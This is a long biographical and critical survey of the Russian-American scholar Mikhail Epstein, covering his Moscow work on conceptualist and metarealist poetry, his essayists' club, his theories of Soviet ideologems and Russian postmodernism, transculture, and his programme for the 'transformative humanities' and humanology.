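# Mikhail Epstein's career, from Moscow philology to cultural theory at Emory and essays on AI

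## Philologist, critic and organiser of discussion groups in Moscow, 1967 to 1990

Mikhail Epstein (also spelled Epshtein), born in Moscow in 1950, is a Russian-American literary scholar and cultural theorist who has spent most of his career at Emory University in Atlanta. He is known as the critic who named one of the main tendencies in late Soviet poetry. He is also known for his theory of Russian postmodernism, for the hundreds of terms he has coined and, since 2023, for his experiments with AI and his essays defending it. Much of this later work draws on his Soviet literary training and the discussion groups he ran in Moscow in the 1980s.

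### Training and posts

Epstein studied philology at Moscow State University from 1967 to 1972. Philology, the combined study of language and literature, was the usual Soviet name for a literature degree, and his Emory University curriculum vitae lists the five years as equivalent to a bachelor's and a master's degree. He specialised in literary theory and the history of Russian literature, and wrote his thesis on the functions of the dénouement, where a work's plot resolves. The theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's belated influence on Moscow intellectuals was then at its height, as Miller-Pogacar (1995) explains in *Mikhail Epstein's Transcultural Visions*, her introduction to a volume of Epstein's essays that she translated. Epstein took from Bakhtin an interest in borders and applied it to those between generations, religions and classes within a single culture.

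From 1973 to 1978 he was a researcher in the theory department of the World Literature Institute, part of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. There he learned the structuralism of Yuri Lotman, who analysed literature as part of a culture's system of signs, according to Thomas Epstein's dictionary article *Mikhail N. Epstein*.

InteLnet's short biography, *Mikhail N. Epstein*, records that he joined the Union of Soviet Writers in 1978, in its section for literary studies and criticism. Membership mattered a great deal to a critic without a salaried job, because it gave him professional standing and Soviet courts could prosecute adults without recognised work as "parasites". In *Who I Am and Why I Decided to Start Intelnet*, Epstein describes the main benefit as being able to stay at home, reading and writing about whatever interested him. But his philosophical work and essays stayed unpublished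 for a long time, and Miller-Pogacar attributes several professional setbacks to prejudice against his Jewish origins and to his taste for avant-garde writing. He also lectured for the union's Moscow section of literary education, until 1989 according to his Emory CV but only until 1985 according to an earlier CV, *List of my book*, on his Durham University site.

His doctoral dissertation came late. Both CVs date it to 1988 to 1990 and give its title as "The Semantics of the Slavonic Word-Image and the Structure of Its Associative Connections", but neither gives a date of defence. *Mikhail Epstein*, a member profile from the Association for Slavic, East European, and Eurasian Studies, lists a Ph.D. from the Institute of Slavic and Balkan Studies in Moscow, which the Emory CV also names. He probably completed the degree by 1990, though a range of years on a CV is weak evidence for a defence.

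Part of the dissertation became the 1990 book *Nature, the World, the Mystery of the Universe*. It catalogues the landscape imagery that Russian poets built up from the eighteenth to the twentieth century and treats it as a single system that belongs to the whole tradition.

### Conceptualism and metarealism

By then Epstein had made his name writing about living poets. He told ASEEES that in the 1980s he began to ask how the study of literature might influence literature itself and help new currents define themselves. He tried this in public on 8 June 1983, when he read ten theses on new poetry at the Central House for Arts Workers in Moscow. The Communist leadership had allowed only one method, socialist realism, since 1932. In a note to the English text of *Theses on Metarealism and Conceptualism*, Epstein (1999) calls the evening probably the first public event in half a century at which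 anyone in the USSR proclaimed rival artistic "isms". Several of the poets he was classifying joined the discussion afterwards.

In Epstein's theses, conceptualism works with ideas that have lost their connection to reality. The poet attaches an abstract notion to a thing, like a label, to show that the two do not fit. The standard example is Dmitry Prigov's verse about a militia-man, the ordinary Soviet policeman, which plays with this stock figure of mass consciousness until the reader notices how little the grand idea has to do with the man in uniform. Vsevolod Nekrasov wrote largely with interjections and connecting words such as "eh" and "yet" because, as Epstein saw it, ideology had corrupted nouns like "love" and "country". Lev Rubinshtein went furthest, composing from ready-made blocks of language like those in catalogue entries and official memoranda.

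Metarealist poets, by contrast, try to rejoin idea and thing. An ordinary metaphor likens something real to something imagined, but metarealists treat both sides as real and look for the level at which they are one. In a poem by Ivan Zhdanov, for instance, rain is the sea held in the beaks of birds. Read as a metarealist line, this makes sea and rain two states of one substance, which the birds carry from one to the other. Olga Sedakova represents the extreme of this tendency, with images that Epstein describes as pure religious archetypes. The metarealists favour large, old words such as light, earth, wind, night and garden.

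Epstein compared metarealism and conceptualism to the two sides of a medieval dispute over whether general ideas such as truth and beauty exist in their own right or only as words and notions. Metarealism corresponds to the first position and conceptualism to the second. He thought a culture needed both, since conceptualists strip words of dead meanings and metarealists give them new ones. He also insisted that the two were ends of a scale and that poets could fall anywhere between them. Alexander Eremenko, who put technical jargon into landscape poems, stood halfway along it, as did Alexei Parshchikov and Ilya Kutik, who wrote a poetry of the visible object that Epstein called presentism. Such a scale can include almost any poet, which made it useful for describing them but hard to prove wrong.

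The theses appeared in print in a newspaper article in 1984, a long essay in the journal *Voprosy literatury* in 1986, and *The Paradoxes of Innovation* (1988), a 416-page book on the development of literature in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The book develops them in its discussion of how poetry renews itself. Epstein argued in 1983 that an epoch reaches the limits of its possibilities when exact contemporaries move in opposite directions. In the 1960s the opposition was between lifelike realism, exemplified by Alexander Tvardovsky, and playful metaphor, exemplified by Andrei Voznesensky. From the mid-1970s the opposition between the two new movements replaced it, and the old quarrel continued but no longer mattered much. The almanacs that Epstein names as the earliest Soviet introductions to both groups of poets date from 1988 and 1989, so his description of the movements circulated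 before much of their work was easy to find.

Conceptualist verse struck some readers as trivial and others as blasphemous, and Epstein worked hard to defend it. He argued that repetition cleans the language, because a poet who repeats a slogan often enough makes its emptiness plain. A more speculative defence, published in the journal *Novyi mir* in 1989, likened avant-garde artists to the holy fools of medieval Russia, who invited ridicule and humiliated themselves for the sake of a value higher than beauty or good manners. This reading is generous, and a hostile reader could agree that the artists invited ridicule without agreeing that they served a higher value. Epstein's classification of the poets has lasted better. Thomas Epstein credits him with a new canon that "in fact has held", although the same article counts Eremenko among the metarealists, whereas the 1983 theses had placed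 Eremenko in between.

### The Essayists' Club and collective improvisation

Moscow intellectuals had long met in private apartments to discuss what they could not discuss in public. Belugina's *Mikhail Sheinker and Aleksandr Chachko's Seminar and the Institution of Aesthetic Discussions* (2022) describes one such seminar on unofficial art, which met once or twice a month from 1974 to 1984 and was most popular between 1978 and 1982. Epstein founded the Essayists' Club in this setting in 1982, and it differed from other groups in that its members wrote.

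Epstein called the sessions collective improvisations, and counts 72 of them between 1982 and 1987, roughly one a month. Between five and fifteen people took part. According to Epstein, in *Toward an Interdisciplinary Community*, the regulars included the physicist Boris Tseitlin, the mathematician and poet Vladimir Aristov, the sociologist Iosif Bakshtein, the literary scholar Olga Vainshtein and Liudmila Polshakova, whom he lists once as a philologist and once as a housewife. Each approached the topic from his or her own field, or swapped, so that a physicist might write as a linguist. The usual session ran as follows:

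1. The participants proposed topics, chose one and divided its aspects among themselves (30 to 40 minutes).
2. Each wrote an essay on his or her aspect, in silence (one hour).
3. They read the essays aloud and discussed them (one hour).
4. Each wrote a short comment on, or summary of, what the group had produced so far (15 minutes).
5. They read and discussed these second texts (20 to 30 minutes).
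6. Someone gathered all the sheets into one collective text.

A full session took a little over three hours. The first was in spring, when Muscovites were changing their heavy winter hats for lighter ones, and the group took hats as its topic. Participants wrote about the hat under the traditional aesthetic categories of the heroic, the tragic, the comic and the idyllic. A man who tears off his hat and tramples on it, for example, expresses heroic despair, while a hat laid on the grass is idyllic because top and bottom rest on the same level. Epstein valued the exercise because it made the grand categories seem faintly silly and raised the hat to the rank of an eternal idea.

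Epstein preferred topics such as hats, birthdays and punctuation marks to "freedom" or "evil" because logicians hold that the narrower a concept is, the richer its content, and because philosophers had already worn out the general ones. The narrower topics also belonged to no discipline, so no member could claim authority over them. The members called themselves "metaphysical soldiers", who had to explain spoons and forks while generals like Hegel and Kant surveyed existence from a hilltop.

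The group also tried harder variants. In one, each person started a separate topic, and the sheets moved round the table every ten or fifteen minutes until everyone had written on every topic, so seven people produced forty-nine fragments. In another, each writer also had to connect the topic on the sheet with their own. One round combined money, people's attitudes to their own names, and the village. Epstein admits that some of the links were forced. Others were more convincing, such as the ideas that names circulate in social exchange as money does in economic exchange, and that the village, short of money, also used patronymics instead of surnames.

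Epstein (1999) argues in *Improvisational Community* that without writing, a session dissolves into an exchange of opinions, and one person with a strong will to speak turns all the others into an audience. An hour of silence lets each participant develop a line of thought before hearing anyone else's. He acknowledges in the same chapter that the texts were as a rule inferior to what a scholar or writer produces alone. The main product, he writes, was "the expansion of consciousness" in those who took part, some of whom later said that a session had given them the initial idea for more substantial work. These results are difficult to check from outside, because the papers went into Epstein's own archive and most of the testimony for the method is his.

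The group moved from general objects to single ones. Participants brought in belongings, such as a spoon or a candy wrapper, and showed each beside written reflections on it, in what they called the lyrical museum. The texts were meant to show how much of each object no description could capture, whereas an ordinary museum treats an object as a sign of something else, such as a civilisation or a great man's life. The members had planned to hold the exhibition in a gallery, but they met what Epstein calls "tacit political resistances" and held it in a participant's apartment.

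### From the apartment to the public hall

The later groups had more freedom because glasnost, the policy of openness that Mikhail Gorbachev introduced in the mid-1980s, loosened control over the press and public meetings. Much that had been underground could now be done openly. In 1986 Epstein helped found the Image and Thought association, whose main project was a Bank of New Ideas and Terms.

The Bank took deposits of ideas from any field of the humanities. According to Intelnet, the website where Epstein later revived the Bank in electronic form, its premise was that scholarly articles often contain no new idea or bury it under supporting material, while the most original ideas fall between disciplines and no specialist committee will accept them. A council of seven or nine members from different professions therefore judged each idea by itself. They considered how surprising and original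 it was, how well facts and logic supported it, its elegance, its breadth, its usefulness to other fields and whether anyone could put it into practice. Each member gave a mark out of ten. The council rejected ideas that averaged below five and graded those above seven "outstanding". An average above nine would have earned the grade "idea of genius", but no deposit in Moscow reached it. Anyone with three accepted ideas received the title of "mastermind". The titles are plainly half a joke, but the complaint about scholarship was serious, and so was the attempt to state criteria for judging ideas in the humanities, which scholars seldom do.

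In 1988 Epstein became director of the Laboratory of Contemporary Culture at Moscow's Experimental Center of Creativity. It was his largest and most public project. The laboratory held a monthly programme of lectures, readings and discussions on subjects from the Stalin cult to world religions and contemporary poetry. He argued at the opening that new cultural movements should begin in a laboratory, where people the regime had kept apart could mix and try things out.

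Sources disagree about when the groups closed. Epstein dates the end of the Essayists' Club to 1987, Image and Thought to 1988 and the Laboratory to 1990. The Wilson Center's biography, *Mikhail Naumovich Epstein*, gives 1988, 1989 and 1989 respectively, and Thomas Epstein, writing more than a decade later, describes Image and Thought as still active. Informal groups seldom end on a definite date, and some of these dates may mark when Epstein stopped taking part rather than when the group closed.

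Openness also gave a platform to Epstein's opponents. Miller-Pogacar reports that members of Pamyat, a nationalist and antisemitic movement, came to several of his public lectures to heckle and threaten him. He left for the United States in 1990.

A year later, he won the Andrei Bely Prize for literary criticism and scholarship. His Emory University CV describes it as the first non-governmental literary prize in the USSR, awarded in Leningrad, now St Petersburg, since 1978. The editors of *Chasy*, an underground typescript journal, had set it up for writers whom the official system ignored. The winner received one rouble, an apple and a bottle of vodka.

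## Emigration and scholarship at Emory

Epstein spent the spring of 1990, his first semester in the United States, as a visiting professor at Wesleyan University in Connecticut. His *Courses Taught* lists two subjects from that semester: the avant-garde in twentieth-century Russian poetry, and Soviet ideological thinking and language. Emory University in Atlanta appointed him assistant professor that autumn and released him for his first year, which he spent in Washington studying Soviet ideological language as a fellow of the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars and its Kennan Institute for Russian studies. He began teaching at Emory in 1991.

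He rose quickly at Emory, becoming an associate professor in 1995, according to his university CV. In 1998 he was the first to win the college's award for distinguished research, which brought a research professorship, and in 2000 he became Samuel Candler Dobbs Professor of Cultural Theory and Russian Literature. His graduate courses included one on Western and Russian postmodernism and another on philosophy and religion in Russia, which Emory also listed under history and theology.

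Epstein won two international prizes around the time of the Dobbs appointment. The magazine *Lettre International* and the city of Weimar held an essay contest on whether to liberate the future from the past or the past from the future. His "Chronocide: a Prologue to the Resurrection of Time" was one of ten winners among 2,500 anonymous entries from 123 countries. In December 2000 he received the Liberty Prize for his contribution to cultural relations between Russia and the United States.

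Emory University's faculty page still listed Epstein as holding the Dobbs chair in January 2026, but other web pages from that year list him as professor emeritus. The university is the better authority on its own appointments, so he had probably not retired by then. But faculty pages are often slow to change, and he may have retired since.

### The language of Soviet ideology

The year in Washington produced a 94-page study, *Relativistic Patterns in Totalitarian Thinking* (Epstein, 1991). Epstein begins by rejecting two existing views of how ideology relates to language. One came from general semantics, a school Alfred Korzybski founded in the 1930s. Its members treated ideology as a disease of language, in which words like "democracy" lose touch with anything specific and people fight over fictions. They thought more careful speech would cure it. The other view, which Epstein finds in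 the Soviet theorist Valentin Voloshinov and the French critic Roland Barthes, was that ideology runs through all language because words always carry values. Epstein objects that complaining about the weather is also a value judgement, and if that counts as ideology, the term no longer identifies anything peculiar to Soviet speech.

Epstein distinguishes words that only describe, such as "house", from words that only evaluate, such as "good". Soviet ideology relied on words that do both, which he calls ideologems.

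The Russian nouns *posobnik* and *spodvizhnik* both refer to a person who helps someone else, but each also expresses a judgement of that person. A standard Soviet dictionary marks *posobnik* (roughly "accomplice") as disapproving and defines it as a helper in evil or criminal activities. It marks *spodvizhnik* (roughly "comrade-in-arms") as lofty. In the Soviet press, Felix Dzerzhinsky, the founder of the secret police, was therefore Lenin's *spodvizhnik*, while Goebbels was Hitler's *posobnik*.

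Epstein thinks this matters because it leaves no opening for argument. The sentence "Lenin is the greatest man in human history" has a subject and a predicate, and a reader can dispute the link between them. An ideologem packs the predicate into the subject, and "one cannot quarrel with a single word". The noun *pochin*, for example, means an initiative that deserves the support of the masses, so a newspaper report that all Soviet people supported the *pochin* of some steelworkers repeated what the noun already meant.

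The technique also works in English, as the translations "accomplice" and "comrade-in-arms" show. In a letter printed in *The Shalin-Epstein Exchange on Russian Postmodernism* (1996), the sociologist Dmitri Shalin remarked that shrewd politicians had used such devices since Thucydides. Epstein argues for treating the Soviet Union separately largely because workers, peasants and intellectuals there all heard the same ideological language all the time.

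Epstein also argues that because the vocabulary had approving and disapproving versions, the authorities could praise or condemn the same act by changing the word. Striving for peace, for example, was called *miroliubie* (love of peace) in a friend and *primirenchestvo* (appeasement) in an opponent. As the study's title suggests, Epstein concludes that Soviet Marxism, which seemed the most rigid of doctrines, was relativist in practice and could make use of almost any idea. This made it similar to postmodernism, the late twentieth-century outlook that rejects any central or objective truth.

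### Two Russian postmodernisms

That comparison grew into the central thesis of *After the Future* (1995), the book that established Epstein among English-speaking readers. Its key chapter, *The Origins and Meaning of Russian Postmodernism* (Epstein, 1995), takes its definition of postmodernism from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, in which simulation is the most important feature. An imitation is meant to represent something real, whereas a simulation replaces reality and seems more real than what it replaced. A simulation is not a lie, because a lie requires a separate truth to distort.

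Epstein then argues that Russian rulers had produced reality in this way for centuries. Prince Vladimir imposed Christianity in 988 on a country that hardly knew it. Peter the Great ordered newspapers and academies into existence and built his capital on a swamp. The Soviet state went further, staging a celebration of labour to get labour done on each *subbotnik*, a day of unpaid "voluntary" work, while its shops offered the idea of a sausage with no real meat in it. This history is very selective, and Epstein calls his proposals "loose hypotheses" and admits that generalising about a whole people is risky.

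Epstein next turns to socialist realism, the compulsory artistic style of the Stalin years. It followed a period in which modernism had dominated Russian culture, from the symbolists and futurists before the revolution to the experimental writers of the 1920s. Officials condemned modernism as individualist and obsolete. They promoted a mixture of classical, romantic and realist styles instead, which narrowed the gap between elite and mass culture and claimed to combine the best of all earlier ages. Marxism itself became a mixture, since nationalists, liberals and ecologists all had to present their views as Marxist. Epstein considers these features postmodern. But socialist realism lacked irony, and he calls it "postmodernism with a modernist face". In his account, it was the naive phase of Russian postmodernism, when artists seriously presented ideological images as reality.

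The ironic phase began with a few poets in the late 1950s and became a movement in the 1970s, with the conceptualists. They were reacting against a revival of modernism in the 1960s, and they felt a kind of nostalgia for Stalinist art because its clichés gave them their material. The painters Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid, for example, showed Stalin surrounded by Muses. The conceptualists played with heroic labour and the communist future as signs, whereas the socialist realists had treated them as reality.

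Epstein also explains why Russia had two postmodernisms and the West only one. Western modernism lasted until the 1960s, and when Western artists stopped looking for a reality behind signs, they immediately began to play with the signs. In Russia, the state cut modernism off in the 1930s, and signs were so respected that artists could not joke about them for decades.

This account conflicts with that of the American critic Fredric Jameson, who explains postmodernism as the culture of late capitalism. If he is right, a country without a consumer economy should not have it. In *A Draft Essay on Russian and Western Postmodernism*, Epstein replies that ideas circulated in Soviet society as goods do in a market. Marx described capitalist exchange as commodities turning into money and back into commodities. In Epstein's Soviet version, reality turned into an idea and back into reality, as officials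 converted each fact into evidence of historical progress and its value grew with each interpretation. He concludes that there are "one-and-a-half" postmodernisms, a single condition with an economic basis in the West and an ideological one in the East. The analogy has an obvious weakness, since ideological credit, unlike money, could not buy goods.

### Objections to the theory

Marjorie Perloff, a scholar of modern poetry at Stanford University, raised the best-known objection before the book came out. Her *Russian Postmodernism* (1993) responds to Epstein's essay in *The Third Wave*, a 1991 anthology of new Russian poetry. She asks how Russia could have a postmodernism comparable to the American one when Stalinism had suppressed the modernism that should have come before it.

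Perloff supports this doubt with two comparisons. American conceptual artists of the 1960s and 1970s rejected the notion of hidden meaning, while Prigov, as Epstein describes him, exposes the hidden formula of Soviet hero-worship. Perloff considers that satire or parody, almost the opposite of the American movement. She also compares a poem by Alexei Parshchikov with one by his American translator, Michael Palmer. Parshchikov's poem has rhymed stanzas, a constant scene and a single speaker, whereas the scene and speaker in Palmer's keep shifting. She thinks Parshchikov is closer to French modernists such as Pierre Reverdy. Her reading is careful, but she acknowledges that the sample is very small.

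*Symposium on Russian Postmodernism* (McGann, Chernetsky and colleagues, 1993) records an e-mail debate about Perloff's essay from October and November 1992. Vitaly Chernetsky, then at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that the Stalin years were not a gap, because their art had its own logic, which a theorist had to explain. He also denied that the conceptualists were merely exposing something. Komar and Melamid had signed their names to "Our goal is communism", a slogan that hung all over the Soviet Union, and he thought this took up exactly the challenge that Marcel Duchamp had set Western artists. Perloff agreed that her remarks had been superficial but still found the connection hard to see. Arkadii Dragomoshchenko, one of the poets Epstein had classified, was unconvinced for other reasons, and likened Epstein's scheme to trying to play chess with Go stones.

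Epstein has a good answer to the question about missing modernism, which is that Russia had a great deal of it before Stalin, so Stalinist culture did come after modernism. Shalin's criticism is harder to answer. He points out that socialist realists turned against modernism only in art. In politics and economics they celebrated scientific rationalism, technological growth, bureaucratic control and a planned utopia, all central to the modern outlook that postmodernists reject. He adds that official writers fiercely guarded their personal reputations, which is hard to reconcile with Epstein's claim that the style dissolved individual authorship. Many Soviet citizens also never confused the slogans with the life around them.

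Epstein partly retreats from this claim in a long note to his chapter, where he suggests that socialist realism was "neither avant-gardist nor postmodernist" but a lengthy transition between the two. The avant-garde was serious and pure in style, socialist realism serious and eclectic, and postmodernism playful and eclectic. This version is easier to defend because socialist realism no longer has to be postmodern in every respect. But it is also a weaker claim than the one in the main text, since it leaves Russia with only one postmodernism, preceded by a long transition.

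The more modest claim still explains the Soviet causes of conceptualist art, which Perloff's comparison with America leaves out. The conceptualists worked with Soviet clichés because they had grown up among them, so their art did not need a Western model.

### Transculture and InteLnet

Emigration also changed how Epstein thought about culture. In Moscow he had drawn on culturology, a Russian field that took shape in the 1960s and 1970s and studied culture as a whole instead of dividing it among history, art and literature. Miller-Pogacar counts Lotman, Sergei Averintsev and Georgy Gachev among the writers behind this turn to culture and says their schools tacitly opposed socialist realism. Epstein wanted to turn culturology into a practice. He called the result transculture, a sphere in which people choose elements from many cultures instead of staying within the one they were born into.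 The premise is that every culture is incomplete, so people who stay within one miss what others could offer.

Epstein distinguishes transculture from the two models he met in America. The melting pot takes immigrants out of their original cultures but merges them into a single national one. Multiculturalism keeps the cultures apart and encourages pride in a group identity based on race, ethnicity or sex. For a Russian in Atlanta, the melting pot would mean becoming an American, and multiculturalism would mean belonging to a Russian community with its own place in American life. Transculture would let the same person keep Russian poetry, drop Russian politics and take up Buddhist meditation, without having to represent any of these cultures as a whole.

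Epstein writes in *After the Future* that culture lets people live within society and be free from it. Shalin answers that culture can be oppressive too. People who appeal to an "authentically Russian" or "authentically Serbian" culture often do so to shut others out, and it may take social institutions to stop them. Shalin accepts that transculture opposes such appeals, but he objects that Epstein treats society mainly as a constraint, although a person needs its protection to choose freely among cultures.

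Epstein developed the idea in *Transcultural Experiments* (1999), which he wrote with the American scholar Ellen Berry, and tested it by repeating his Moscow collective improvisations at American universities. He also moved another Moscow project onto the World Wide Web, although in McGann and colleagues' 1992 symposium he had apologised for joining late because he could not cope with e-mail. Less than three years later, in 1995, he opened InteLnet, short for "intellectual network", a website for exchanging ideas across the humanities.

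Its best-known part was an electronic version of the Bank of New Ideas. This opened the Bank to contributors anywhere, when previously only people within reach of its council in Moscow could easily take part. Visitors were asked for a new idea, stated so that others could judge it on its own, and the criteria were the same as in Moscow.

The Institute for Social Inventions in London gave the Bank its 1995 Social Innovations Award for creativity. The citation, which the Emory University CV quotes, placed it among "the most imaginative, feasible and potentially transformative schemes". The site had opened that year, so the judges were assessing a promising design before they could know what ideas it would attract. Epstein later started other sites, including "The Gift of a Word" in 2000, which he used to circulate new Russian words.

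### Two histories of late Soviet thought

His longest research project at Emory began in 1992, with a grant from the National Council for Soviet and East European Research to study Russian thought since 1950. The main results in English appeared as *The Phoenix of Philosophy* (2019) and *Ideas Against Ideocracy* (2022). Both cover the years from Stalin's death in 1953 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. In them, Epstein challenges the common view that little thought existed in this period besides official Marxism. According to the Wilson Center biography, he classified and analysed eight schools of thought.

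Both books start from the idea of ideocracy, or rule by an ideology. Epstein argues that perhaps no other nation has surrendered its social, cultural and even economic life so completely to philosophical concepts, in reply to critics who often describe Russian philosophy as a pale reflection of Western philosophy. The Soviet state justified its farms, courts and novels by a theory of history, so anyone who questioned the theory was also questioning the state. Philosophers after Stalin therefore had the unusual task of using philosophy to escape a system based on philosophical ideas.

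Epstein sees two opposed tendencies in Russian thought. One seeks a general idea to unify society, and ultimately leads to ideocracy and totalitarianism. The other defends the irreplaceable value of the individual. Among the non-Marxist trends he set out to study in the early 1990s were personalism, which starts from the worth of each person, and neo-Slavophilism, which looks to Russia's distinctive national traditions. Rejecting Marxism did not by itself put a thinker on the individual's side, since a neo-Slavophile who placed the nation above the person would be replacing one general idea with another.

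Shalin's point about citizens who did not believe the slogans applies here too. Fear, habit and shortages also kept the Soviet system going, and a history of philosophy can easily overrate the role of ideas. But the books do not depend on the strongest form of the claim. Soviet thinkers had good reason to see official doctrine as what confined them, which is enough to explain why so much of their work opposed it.

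In December 2023 Epstein shared the Modern Language Association's Aldo and Jeanne Scaglione Prize for Studies in Slavic Languages and Literatures for *Ideas Against Ideocracy*, which he had begun researching 31 years earlier. The association is the main American scholarly society for languages and literature.

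## The Durham centre and the programme for inventive humanities

For much of the three decades he spent on the history of Soviet thought, Epstein also considered whether scholars of the humanities should change culture as well as study it. He spent the 2002–2003 academic year working on the future of the humanities as a fellow of Emory's Center for Humanistic Inquiry, and published an 864-page book in Russian on the subject in 2004. Emory granted him $30,000 for 2008–2009 to support "A Manifesto for the Techno-Humanities: How the Humanities Can Change the World".

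The "techno" in this title probably referred to the Greek *techne*, which meant any art or craft, and had little to do with machines. Epstein uses that older sense in *Towards the Techno-Humanities*, a manifesto in ARTMargins with nearly the same name. Plato applied the word to medicine, lyre-playing, carpentry and even prophecy. Epstein argues that technology took over the word and that the humanities should reclaim it for the art of founding movements, disciplines and intellectual communities.

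### A practice for the humanities

Epstein argues for such an art by analogy. Each of the three main branches of learning studies one part of the world, and two of them have a practice that changes what they study. *The Transformative Humanities* (2012), the book that came out of the project, starts from the same analogy.

| Object of study | Branch of learning | Practice that transforms it |
|---|---|---|
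| Nature | Natural sciences | Technology |
| Society | Social sciences | Politics |
| Culture | Humanities | ? |

Epstein proposes to fill the empty place with the transformative humanities, which create new ideas, terms and practices as well as study existing ones. In a summary for his publisher's blog, he blames the crisis of the humanities on scholars who have withdrawn into the texts of the past, mostly to criticise and deconstruct them.

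Epstein distinguishes the practice he has in mind from the work of artists, who might also be said to transform culture. In his account, poets and sculptors work on language and marble, and scholars then study the results, whereas his practice comes after the theory. The Russian Symbolists, for instance, wrote poems and developed a theory of symbols, then used the theory to start journals, organise readings and carry Symbolism into other arts. Another of his examples is Esperanto, which Ludwik Zamenhof constructed by comparing existing languages.

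This kind of work typically produces a manifesto. In *A Futurist Turn in the Humanities*, Epstein (2021) applies to manifestos the philosopher John Austin's distinction between utterances that describe something and utterances that do something, such as the words a priest says to marry a couple. A manifesto starts a movement by announcing it, so it can fail but cannot be false. The Russian "Nothingists", for example, issued theirs in 1921 and won no significant support.

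Epstein also separates invention from quality. An invention, in his sense, is a principle that other people can use to make many works. *Anna Karenina* may be the greatest of all novels, but Tolstoy invented nothing with it, whereas Nikolai Karamzin's much slighter story "Poor Liza" (1792) began Russian Sentimentalism. Universities have no post for someone who produces such principles. Epstein imagines Friedrich Nietzsche applying for a junior job in an American philosophy department with *Thus Spake Zarathustra*, which has no references. Nietzsche would most likely be turned away, although dozens of professors have made careers out of studying him.

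The analogy is weaker than it looks, because people practised politics long before anyone studied society systematically. Politics is therefore not applied social science in the way that electronics is applied physics. Epstein's literary examples also weaken the analogy, since he says that most of the key concepts of literary study came from manifestos and that academics clarified them later. In those cases the practice came first, so it cannot have been an application of the scholarship.

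Still, universities employ engineers as well as physicists, and novelists as well as critics, so they could also employ people who invent schools of thought. Epstein's better argument for this more modest claim is that scholars in the humanities write about human beings for human beings, who may change in response, whereas a physicist's statement about an electron does not affect the electron. He compares this to saying "I love you", which refers to a relationship and also alters it. The same is true of some social science, since an economist's forecast can change how people spend, but the argument still gives scholars a reason to consider how their work affects readers.

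### Humanology

The programme covered machines through a discipline that Epstein calls humanology. He had written about it by 2001, and he introduced it at length in *Творческое исчезновение человека* ("The Creative Disappearance of the Human Being"), a 2009 essay in the Moscow journal *Filosofskie nauki*. In it he replies to futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake human intelligence around the middle of the twenty-first century and artificial minds to make up most of the world's population by its end.

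Epstein takes from theology the idea of kenosis, God's emptying of himself, first by creating a world separate from himself and then by becoming a mortal man. His argument has five steps:

1. God made human beings free, and Jewish and Christian theologians see this freedom as a sign of their creator, not as evidence against him.
2. Human beings, made in God's image, also create things that can act without them, and they are passing on to machines abilities such as calculation, design and communication.
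3. They may eventually pass on their independence of thought and action as well.
4. An independent machine would then no more prove that humanity is finished than human freedom proves that God is dead.
5. Humanity would therefore live on in its creations, even if these left the human body behind.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. People do not survive in a thing merely because they made it. In Christian doctrine God dies as a man and rises again, but a species displaced by machines would have no guarantee of returning. Epstein expects the biological human being to recede into the past, and imagines reserves or "anthropoparks" where some of the old way of life might continue. He even treats colonies of computer viruses, created through malice or error, as a degraded form of the human. If a benevolent artificial mind and a plague of viruses both count as humanity living on, the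 prediction that it will live on offers little comfort. The comparison with God will also do little to persuade an atheist, who believes that people can be free without a creator.

Humanology does not depend on the theology. It would study people in an environment that machines have altered, much as ecology studies nature in an environment that people have altered. Eco-humanology would cover whatever in human beings a machine cannot replace, and techno-humanology would cover the abilities that people hand over to machines. Epstein gives a good reason for wanting such a field. Scholars had been able to examine only one kind of intelligence, and nobody can generalise from a single case. Thinking machines would give them other kinds to compare with it.

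His example is handwriting. As long as people wrote by hand to pass on information, nobody thought of the act as especially human. Once computers had replaced handwriting for that purpose, a person who picked up a pen again noticed the touch of the paper, the personality in the script and the movement of the hand, which Epstein likens to a dance. People began to call an ink signature a "wet signature", because "signature" alone could now mean a digital one. A humanologist would look for other activities that people recognise as distinctively human only after machines have taken over their practical purpose.

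The list of such activities changes as technology develops. People now have heart-to-heart talks with chatbots, but in 2009 Epstein named such talks, along with touch, faith and hope, among the things that a technical civilisation would make rare and precious.

### Techno-humanism and technosophia

Epstein did not use his terms consistently. In the 2021 article he defines the "techno-humanities" in nearly the same words as humanology, though he had earlier used the name for the art of founding movements and disciplines. He prefers this name to "posthuman studies", the usual academic name for the area, because "posthuman" sounds like "posthumous" and suggests that people belong to the past. In his view, technological intelligence will supplement and enrich human beings without replacing them.

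That view is the core of techno-humanism, his programme for joining humanist thought with technology. The subtitle of his 2019 Russian book *The Future of the Humanities* lists techno-humanism first, ahead of "creatorics", "erotology" and digital philology.

Technosophia is the role of philosophers in this programme. The literary scholar Arianna Dagnino, in her review *Mikhail Epstein, The Transformative Humanities*, describes it as metaphysics applied to the construction of virtual worlds. The designer of a virtual world has to choose its laws, whereas a physicist studies laws that already hold. The designer must decide whether time can run backwards, whether death is final, and what makes a character the same person after a change of body. These are old questions in metaphysics and ethics, and Epstein wants philosophers to help answer them before anyone builds the world. He has since extended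 the role to artificial life and artificial intelligence. Hegel compared philosophy to the owl of Minerva, which flies only at dusk, when events are over, but Epstein compares it to a skylark, which sings at dawn.

Epstein is right that designers face philosophical questions, but this does not mean they need philosophers. Makers of computer games have been settling such questions for decades by watching what players enjoy. The case for needing philosophers is stronger with artificial minds, where a bad choice could do more harm than it would in a game.

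Epstein also proposed a discipline called horrology, which would study how each achievement of a civilisation can become a means of destroying it. He argues that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 one can speak of a horrology of aviation and of skyscrapers, and that the internet needs one too, because the connections that make it powerful also let viruses spread. He illustrates the idea with the magic pot in the Brothers Grimm's tale, which keeps making porridge until it fills the house and the street. The threats he lists include self-replicating robots more intelligent than people, a scenario he takes from the computer scientist Bill Joy.

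### The centre at Durham

Epstein was able to try the programme out at Durham University in England. He first went there for about three months in early 2011, as a fellow of its Institute of Advanced Study, with a project called "The Future of the Humanities". While there, he worked on completing his book. He also lists two pieces from that year in the institute's journal, *Insights*, including a dialogue on creative thinking with the novelist Andrew Crumey, another fellow.

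*The Transformative Humanities* ends with practical proposals, including, as Caryl Emerson of Princeton University notes in her foreword, a university centre for humanities innovation. Almost immediately, in October 2012, Epstein took leave from Emory to become a professor at Durham and founding director of its Centre for Humanities Innovation. He stayed until September 2015.

Little is recorded about what the centre did. It held a two-day conference in July 2014, "Beyond Crisis: Visions for the New Humanities", to which participants submitted manifestos. It also had a Repository of New Ideas, a successor to Epstein's Bank of New Ideas.

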